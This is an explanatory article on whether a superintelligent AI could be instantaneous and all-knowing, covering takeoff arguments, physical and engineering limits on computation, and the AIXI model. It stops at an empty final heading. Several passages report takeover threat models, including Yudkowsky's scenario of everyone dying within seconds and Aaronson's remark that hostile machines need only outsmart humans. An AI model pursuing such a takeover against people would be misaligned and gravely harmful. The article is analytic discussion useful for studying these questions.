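# Would a superintelligent AI be instantaneous and all-knowing? Limits of computation, physics and action

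## What it means to call an AI instantaneous and all-knowing

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, across virtually all intellectual tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Some describe a mind that thinks of everything at once, knows whatever anyone could know and acts without delay, unconstrained by time, energy, data or materials. Others argue that hard limits on computation will keep any AI from getting far beyond people. Both views combine claims about speed, reasoning, knowledge and action, but each of those claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a machine might think very fast and still be poor at predicting next month's weather.

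### Superintelligence and its forms

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its standard for superintelligence is much higher. On virtually any problem people care about, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on that one problem for ten years. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because its skill is limited to Go. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, since with better tools they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

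The paper also predicts that the machine would finish at least ten times faster than the experts. A system that spent a whole year on one problem could still meet this extremely high standard, because it doesn't require an instant answer.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might exceed a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, adds Bostrom's condition that it be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom thought that each form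 could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things.

Speed and quality of thought are easy to confuse. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge offered a good test of the difference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, counted in elementary operations. Latency is the delay before one result arrives, and throughput is the number of results that arrive per second. A postal service may need two days to deliver any single letter and still deliver a million letters a day. Adding vans and staff raises throughput but may not reduce latency.

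Serial computation consists of steps that must wait for one another. Bread dough has to rise before it is baked, and a second baker can't make it rise faster. Parallel computation consists of steps that can happen at the same time, as when ten people peel a sack of potatoes together. *Superintelligence 5* relates this distinction to Bostrom's forms with the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would alone.

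Extra hardware most easily increases the amount of work an AI can do in parallel. A company that doubles its stock of chips can run twice as many copies of its AI, but each copy's chain of reasoning may take as long as before. Genewein and colleagues count both deeper serial computation and broader parallel computation among the advantages of machines over brains, but only the first shortens reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

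### Where the godlike image comes from

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In the passage, which Vinge quotes at length, Good doesn't specify how fast the explosion would happen or claim that the machine would have perfect knowledge.

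Speed came with Vinge. He called the event the Singularity and wrote that it would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He also mentioned a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. The religious vocabulary is there too: Vinge toyed with a future full of "benevolent gods", and ended on the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension. (Taken literally, that is a modest standard. Humans have outgrown the comprehension of dogs without knowing everything.)

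A simple calculation made the idea of an instantaneous AI more precise. Suppose that AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and that computer speed doubles after two years. Running twice as fast, the AIs need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and in theory the machine then reaches infinite speed.

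Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, published a scenario of this kind in 1996. Two years later, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) declined to defend it as a forecast. He explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He actually expected that once an AI with transhuman scientific ability was running, the Singularity would follow "between one hour and one year later". The short end of that range relied on fast physical infrastructure, above all nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), which he admitted he understood only as an amateur.

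Writers came to call such a jump a hard takeoff. *AI takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, gives its length as minutes, days or months. Yudkowsky mentioned seconds in 2021, when he described his main expectation as ordinary economic growth "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", but that is how long the deaths take. He didn't say how long the machine would have been thinking and preparing by then, so his remark is consistent with either a long, quiet preparation or a short one.

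None of these writers defends the full picture of an instantaneous, all-knowing AI. Vinge and Yudkowsky argued for extreme speed, but their arguments were thin in places. In the mailing-list debate collected in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely future, followed by one in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to organise the debate around Vinge's reasons, complained that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend" his opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come.

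The fuller version of the idea comes mostly from people who reject it. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether hard problems would keep AI weak, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who describes a "godlike" intelligence coming into being "in a blink of an AI" and calls this scenario almost certainly wrong. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and recognise but which correspond to nothing in physiology.

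The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* comes closest to admitting this belief. Its writer used to think that a superintelligence would "go to infinite intelligence within a second". The post abandons the idea because self-improvement would be laborious and somebody has to manufacture new computing hardware and plug it in. One reader replied that the post had shown that limits exist but had not ruled out a one-second takeoff. The reader has a point, because a limit has to be quantified before it can rule out a specific timeline.

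### The strong claim as an argument

The strong claim is the view that a superintelligence would be so fast and knowledgeable that resource limits would not matter to it. Since critics have described it more often than anyone has defended it, its supporting argument needs reconstructing. A fair version has five premises:

1. The machine thinks so fast that time hardly passes while it thinks.
2. It can work out any answer that exists.
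3. It can know or infer any fact.
4. It can turn a thought into a result without delay.
5. If any shortage remains, it can improve itself out of it.

Therefore limits of time, energy, data and materials are irrelevant to it.

The conclusion depends on the absolute words in the premises. If the first premise were weakened to "a million times faster than a person" and the second to "most questions that interest people", the argument would support only a weaker conclusion, that the machine could do a great deal with its resources. The second and third premises sound alike but also need separate treatment. Enough thought will solve a sudoku, because the puzzle contains all the information its solution requires, but to learn the number inside a sealed envelope, someone has to open the envelope or find a trace of the number elsewhere.

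An AI can be very fast without being instantaneous, and the faster it thinks, the longer it must wait, by its own clock, for events in the outside world. Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. For such a mind, one second of outside time holds eleven and a half days of thought, and an hour-long experiment lasts 114 years. Bostrom suggested that a speed superintelligence might cope in part by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where its surroundings could keep up. Current systems are also fast but not instantaneous, though the effect is milder. Among recent feats, Genewein and colleagues list an AI port of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is astonishingly quick for work of that size, but too slow for someone who needs the result the same day.

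Being well informed is similarly different from being all-knowing. Today's language models are well informed: they can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, according to the same source. An all-knowing system would also need to know facts that nobody recorded and no surviving evidence reveals, and facts about the future. *The Power of Intelligence* argues from chaos theory that no amount of intelligence can supply some of those facts about the future.

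A machine in conflict with people would only need to be stronger than its opponents. It would not need to be all-powerful, meaning able to bring about anything at all. Similarly, chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades even though nobody has solved chess, because they only need to play better than their opponents, not perfectly.

### Three positions on limits

Two other claims conflict with the strong claim, and with each other at least as much. The relative claim is that a superintelligence has real limits, but that they are so far above human level that they would not protect people. The early-limit claim is that limits of computation, data or physical action take effect early enough to keep AI close to human power.

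Naam argues for something near the early-limit claim. He thinks the difficulty of creating a mind rises faster than the mind's intelligence, so each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before and the process gradually stops. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses the relative claim to argue against this. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines hostile to humanity would not have to solve every hard problem efficiently; "they'd merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than the ones humans evolved.

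In the debate with Pinker, Aaronson also gives a reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all constrained the size of the human brain, and evolution never optimised it for subjects such as algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if such a brain were close to the best that physics permits. As a finite standard of comparison, he suggests a mind that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

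Pinker objects on different grounds. He regards "intelligence" as a label for many separate mechanisms, each good for particular jobs, and thinks engineers learn nothing by extrapolating the label. He does expect machines to beat people at one task after another. His objection is a serious one to careless talk of intelligence as a single quantity that rises without end. It is weaker against Google DeepMind's definition, which is based on how a system performs across tasks, regardless of how many mechanisms it uses.

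Much of the public argument mistakenly treats proof of a limit as reassurance, because it considers only the strong claim and the early-limit claim. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong post about unpredictability, objected to this. The post introduced its subject as a challenge to the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans. The commenter believed in the headroom but not in omniscience, saw no tension between those positions, and wanted separate posts about the two subjects. Logically, the commenter is right. Showing that a superintelligence could not do some particular thing refutes the strong claim but doesn't show which of the other two claims is true. That requires evidence about how high the limits are compared with human abilities.

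### The limits that the DeepMind authors list

Genewein and colleagues hold a view close to the relative claim. They think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. Their reasons include processing speed, far larger working memory, and the ease of copying a program together with everything it has learned. They also say that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit. The last column of the table below, which is not theirs, matches each kind to the premises of the strong claim.

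| Kind of limit | What it covers | Premises it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy cost of erasing information, and ceilings on the speed of computation and on the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold | 1, 5 |
| Real time | Weather, living bodies, economies and societies run at their own pace, and experiments on them must too wherever simulation lacks the precision; large simulations also take time | 3, 4 |
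| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically out of reach, and building the others takes time, energy and materials | 4, 5 |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision, which restrict both prediction and control | 3, 4 |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose cost in time or memory outgrows any practical computer | 2 |
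| Logic | Questions that no program can settle in general, and statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove | 2 |

If the table's entries are correct as stated, they refute the strong claim, because each of its first four premises allows no exceptions and the table lists some. The entries give much less support to the early-limit claim. The paper notes that the limits from complexity theory often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions frequently do well with far less computation.

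The list also does not establish what a superintelligence could achieve in any given field. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to use the list to predict concrete feats, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. General limits constrain what is possible, but we don't know whether each of these feats falls within them, or by how much. For example, knowing the speed of light does not help a biologist work out whether a drug can stop cells from deteriorating.

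Estimates for particular technologies would help here, but they are scarce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes asking how long an advanced AI would need to develop a named technology, or what resources it would need, and says that "almost nobody's thinking about it right now". For ageing, an answer would have to include how many slow experiments on living bodies a better theorist could skip.

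## The physical limits on the speed of thought

The first premise of the strong claim is that a superintelligence thinks so fast that time hardly passes while it thinks. Hardware comparisons favour this premise. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a chip switch billions of times a second. Nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while a pulse in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In both respects the machine is more than a million times faster.

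The speed of thought depends on how many consecutive steps a thought takes and how long it takes to move data, as well as on switching speed. Faster switching would therefore not necessarily let an artificial mind think a million times faster than a person, like the one Vinge imagined. Brains need few consecutive steps because billions of neurons work at once. A person recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred firings in a row. Today's AI systems go through far more steps than that, and they spend much of their time moving data around.

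### Fast switches and slow answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* compares the speed and ability of more than 250 models. At the end of October 2026, its five highest-scoring entries wrote between 64 and 97 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes about 60 words a second. People read silently at about four words a second and speak at about two and a half, so the model writes about 15 times as fast as a person reads and 24 times as fast as a person talks. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than the millionfold lead in hardware.

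Computing each token uses up most of the hardware's speed advantage. A model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so it can't start the 500th until it has finished the 499th. The calculation for each token also passes through many layers in order. At 80 tokens a second, a chip running at 3 gigahertz (three billion cycles a second) completes nearly 40 million cycles per token.

The processor spends many of those cycles waiting for data. A model's weights, usually many billions of numbers, store what it has learned. Cerebras (2026), a company that makes AI chips, explains that a conventional graphics processor (GPU) keeps the weights on separate memory chips and has to transfer them to the processor for every token. Splitting the model across more GPUs raises throughput, but the GPUs must then synchronise after every layer. Beyond a certain number, each extra GPU makes a single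 answer slower.

Cerebras sells a processor that gets around this problem. It is an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory right beside 900,000 small cores. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol model generates up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. Whole tasks speed up less. Cerebras reports that the model finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering work 5.6 times faster, and a set of hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. These smaller figures are more believable because the company has an incentive to advertise the biggest number it can.

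Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If an AI agent spends a tenth of its time waiting for other programs to run, even infinitely fast generation would make it at most ten times faster. In May 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported that Cerebras was running another model, Kimi K2.6, at close to 1,000 tokens a second, yet a 500-token response took 5.6 seconds. Generating 500 tokens at that rate takes only about half a second.

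Reasoning adds a much longer delay. The leading models write out a chain of intermediate thoughts before they begin the answer, and longer chains tend to give better answers. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began its answer after about four seconds at its medium setting and scored 51 on a general index of ability. At its maximum setting it scored 57 but took almost four minutes to begin. Claude Opus 5.5 took nearly 11 minutes at its maximum setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average of 19.2 minutes for a complete benchmark task. The makers of these models choose to use the speed of their hardware for more thinking per answer.

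Switches are also no longer speeding up as quickly as they once did. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. In the 1980s, processors got 52% faster each year at working through a single chain of instructions, doubling their speed in about 20 months. By 2018 the rate was 3% a year, or a doubling every 23 years. As gains slowed, chip designers turned to specialised and highly parallel hardware. Google's first AI chip had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural networks.

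Current AI is very far from instantaneous, but that is weak evidence about a future superintelligence. One hardware change made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster within a few months of ordinary commercial competition. A lasting limit on speed would have to come from physics.

### Distance and the size of a mind

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip. The minimum delay grows in proportion to the distance. The last column of this table shows how long each delay would seem to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

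| Distance | One-way delay | Delay as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds | 0.33 milliseconds |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth, at the speed of light | 67 milliseconds | 19 hours |
| Halfway round the Earth, in optical fibre | 100 milliseconds | 28 hours |

If such a mind were split in half between Spain and New Zealand, one half would wait more than two subjective days for the other to reply to a question, so the halves would behave more like two people exchanging letters than like one mind.

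Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) draws the lesson from a 10-gigahertz computer, in which light covers just over an inch per step. A civilisation that wanted its thinkers to be both quick and coherent would keep them small. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out this trade-off in more detail. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the far future of technology, was studying "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. He measured internal delay with a simple ratio:

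S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps that one part of the system can take while a signal travels to it from the other end. For a human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond. This gives S = 1, so a neuron waits about one step for a signal from across the brain. If a system's steps get shorter, S stays the same only if the system shrinks in proportion or uses faster signals. Once its signals travel at the speed of light, shrinking is the only way to keep S from rising.

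Sandberg also considered the mind as a whole, which acts on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so he concluded that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. Dividing that distance by the size of a machine gives a rough ceiling on how much faster than a human it could think as a unit. A machine 30 metres across could think up to a million times as fast as a human, and a data centre one kilometre across up to 30,000 times as fast. A mind spread over the whole surface of the Earth, with its farthest parts 20,000 kilometres apart, could think at most about one and a half times as fast.

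These are my-hand-to-yours estimates for a mind organised like ours, which needs a signal to cross it about once per thought.

A mind organised differently could tolerate longer delays. Sandberg points out that the brain already does this by letting fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, with slower high-level systems stepping in when needed. In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he applies the idea to very large machines, which could be made of small, tightly synchronised units that exchange messages more slowly. The whole machine might look slow from outside, even though its units run so fast that the universe seems frozen to them.

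One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A layer of processors just over a kilometre thick covers an interior filled almost entirely with communication links. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in a trillionth of a second, the time one processing step takes. Zeus would perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but a processor that needed data from a distant part of the machine would have to wait about 40 billion steps.

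The speed of light therefore rules out a mind that is both very large and instantaneous, but it easily allows one that fits in a building and thinks thousands of times faster than any person.

### Four bounds on computation

Physicists have also derived limits from energy, heat and quantum mechanics. The table gives the four that come up most often in discussions of superintelligence. In the formulas, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is absolute temperature, E is energy, m is mass, R is radius, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h divided by 2π.

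| Bound | What it limits | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat released by erasing one bit | At least kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Margolus–Levitin | Elementary steps per second | At most 2E/πħ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second | At most mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein | Bits held in a region | At most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere |

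Landauer's bound applies when a computer loses information, such as when it resets a bit to 0. The bit could have been 0 or 1 before the reset, and afterwards nobody can tell which it was. The laws of motion for the particles involved never merge two different pasts into one, so the difference must survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy required depends on temperature, and at 3 degrees above absolute zero it is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature.

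The bound applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* contrasts NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, with AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each output of NOT has only one possible input, but an output of 0 from AND could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps. It keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without losing information. In principle, it can recover the energy it used.

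In practice the escape is incomplete. Correcting an error means turning several wrong states into one right state, which loses information, and so does dealing with a disorderly outside world. Reversible hardware also saves most energy when it runs slowly. In one example from Sandberg's blog post, cutting a machine's speed to 3% cuts its heat output to a thousandth. This is an excellent bargain for a planet-sized computer with time to spare, but it doesn't help a mind that wants its answer at once. (A more speculative proposal, by Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, generalises Landauer's bound so that a system could pay for lost information in angular momentum or another conserved quantity. It would still have to pay.)

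The Margolus–Levitin bound sets a minimum time for any step of a computation. A quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a state perfectly distinguishable from its previous one. More energy allows faster steps, but only infinite energy would allow a step that takes no time. Lloyd shows that parallel hardware doesn't get round the bound. If a designer divides the energy equally among a thousand logic gates, each gate runs at a thousandth of the speed, and the total number of operations per second stays the same. Some small quantum devices already reach this limit for the tiny energies that act on their bits.

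Bremermann's limit is an older estimate of nearly the same quantity, and the modern figure is four times higher. Lloyd notes that critics faulted its derivation for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The limit's formula depends on mass, not volume, although the forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* describes it as a cap on computation in a given volume of space.

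Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A region of finite size and energy can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, because quantum uncertainty blurs finer distinctions. The bound affects speed indirectly, because a mind that needs more memory than its size and energy allow must add one or the other, and extra size means longer delays. For a kilogram of matter in a litre, Lloyd's estimate of memory capacity from thermodynamics is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, some 10¹¹ times lower than Bekenstein's bound.

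### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined these ideas in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. His "ultimate laptop" would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, a figure that writers on superintelligence often quote as the computing power that physics allows.

Lloyd's figure is an upper limit, and he didn't offer it as a design. To reach it, the laptop would have to convert all its mass into energy and use all of that energy for logic. Its memory would then be a plasma at around a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to control such a plasma, let alone program it. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of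 the Sun.

Even the ultimate laptop isn't instantaneous, because signals take time to cross it. Each of its bits could flip about ten billion times during one crossing, so most of its computing power is parallel. Lloyd considered compressing the laptop to make it more serial. In the extreme case, it becomes a black hole far smaller than a proton, and a signal travels around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The number of operations per second stays the same, but memory falls to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the hole evaporates in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Finding out whether a black hole can compute at all requires a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists did not have when Lloyd wrote.

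His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and even if all of them carried a hundred signals a second, the total would be 10¹⁷. These operations aren't strictly comparable, since one arithmetic operation on a chip involves thousands of operations on single bits, but the gap of more than 20 orders of magnitude is much larger than such differences. Genewein and colleagues report that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If compute per kilogram grew at that rate, going from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would take about 140 years.

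Landauer's bound is a much tighter limit. If each of those 10⁴⁰ operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the rate at which humanity uses energy, so it would have to compute almost entirely reversibly. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation. If each operation erases 10,000 bits, the chip uses about 24,000 times the Landauer minimum. Even without reversible computing, chips might therefore still improve their performance per watt by about four orders of magnitude.

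A superintelligence could not think in literally no time, because finite energy and finite distance both impose delays. These same bounds give little support to the claim that AI would reach its limits early, because the human brain is nowhere near them.

### The limits that engineers meet first

Engineering limits would support the early-limit claim better, because they are much tighter. Heat is the hardest of them to overcome. As a machine gets bigger, the number of processors it can hold grows with its volume, but the surface that sheds their heat grows more slowly. In a blog post, Sandberg calculates how large a solid sphere could be if it cooled only by radiating heat. If it produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, its radius can be at most 29 centimetres before ordinary matter melts. At the much lower power density of a human brain, the radius could reach about two kilometres. Pumped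 coolant and large radiators raise these limits, but the pipes push the processors further apart, which lengthens the delays between them.

Faster computation also produces more heat. Sandberg (1999) considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. Near that rate, the energy of each switch begins to break chemical bonds. If every switch erased a bit, the machine would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre at full speed, and it would vaporise long before reaching that speed.

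Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move stored data to where it is needed, limits language models most directly. Lloyd found the same problem at a much larger scale. A computer that stored 10²³ bits and read them one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would need thousands of years to read its whole memory. Links between chips also cause delays whenever a model is too big for one chip. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares AI chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

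Electrical power limits how many chips can run. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power at most 1.4 million chips like the H100, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses electricity. The power limit restricts throughput more than latency.

All four limits restrict present-day AI, but none is fixed. They depend on materials, chip layout and how much money is spent. Cerebras relieved the memory problem by putting the memory next to the processor, which took a lot of engineering but didn't require new physics. OpenAI could at first offer the faster service only to a small group of customers because it didn't have enough of the hardware.

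## Ideal reasoning and reasoning with limited computation

The second premise of the strong claim is that a superintelligence can work out any answer that exists. The ideal case is a mind with unlimited time and memory that draws every conclusion its evidence supports. Mathematicians have defined such a mind exactly and proved that no computer can run it. A real machine has limited time and memory, so it has to choose which conclusions are worth computing.

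### Knowing everything that follows

A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it already knows. If it knew the rules of chess, it would know the best move in every position, and if it knew the axioms of arithmetic, it would know every theorem that follows from them. It could still be ignorant of ordinary facts about the world.

Most formal theories of decision-making assume logical omniscience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The standard theory of probability, for example, doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical truths. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that if a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π, the theory requires him to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of computation into account, but he suspected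 that it would lead to paradox.

### AIXI, an ideal agent on paper

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains it in detail. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, and it initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment.

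It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards.
2. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
3. It discards every program whose output conflicts with what has happened so far.
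4. It works out the expected reward of every possible plan, averaged over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the first action of the best plan.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this into one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2⁻ᴸ

Here k is the current cycle, m is the last cycle of AIXI's life, and a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The parentheses after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. Each "max" picks AIXI's best action, and each Σ before the reward total sums over the environment's possible responses, much as a chess player looking ahead alternates between her own best moves and her opponent's replies. The last sum covers every program q that would produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ, and L is the length of q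 in bits.

The same weights provide a way to score any other agent. The Legg–Hutter measure, named after Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg, defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2⁻ᴷ V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, there are infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

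This makes AIXI optimal on average, though other agents can beat it in particular environments. If a safe opens with one code and locks forever after a wrong attempt, an agent that always tries 4071 first will beat AIXI when the code is 4071. AIXI also has to learn about the world from experience. Hutter imagines it controlling a humanoid robot and concludes that without a teacher at the start, it "would simply run out of battery". So even perfect reasoning doesn't support the third premise, that a superintelligence can know any fact.

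The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This choice matters little for pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for an agent that acts. They constructed a language that makes AIXI assign a high probability to an environment that seems normal as long as AIXI follows some arbitrary fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever once it departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing from it would not end all reward.

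Depending on the choice of language, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. An earlier result was that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that the same holds for every policy, so it doesn't set AIXI apart. The languages they used are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to single out a natural one.

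*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure's weights because they let environments with descriptions of 100 bits or less, about a dozen characters of text, almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. The measure gives a precise meaning to "more intelligent in general", but it is a poor guide to how well an agent would do in our world.

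### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI needs to know the output of every program, and some programs never finish producing theirs. A program that has been silent for a year might be stuck in a loop or might be about to answer. Deciding which is the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every case. His proof, in modern terms, goes like this:

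1. Suppose there is a program H that always gives the right answer. For any program P and any input, H reports whether P eventually halts on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the code of a program P, it asks H whether P halts when P receives its own code as input. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D halts.
3. Now run D on its own code. If H answers that D halts, D loops forever. If H answers that D loops forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

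A computer can still approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that produces matching output. Its estimate of the total weight can only rise towards the true value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's choice of action lacks even this property, because a program that produces its output late can change which action looks best. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that some procedure eventually settles on the right action, but nobody running it can tell when it has settled.

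Restricting AIXI to finite programs and finite time makes it computable but still far too slow to be practical. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision. It needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per decision, so each extra bit of program length doubles the computation. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. With one second per decision and a million steps for each program, it could cover programs of up to 148 bits, or about 18 characters of text.

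Less exhaustive methods do much better. Hutter reports that one approximation, which samples possible futures instead of checking them all, learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. They also suggest that training a language model to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. It is still unknown how far that approximation can go.

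### What the theorems forbid

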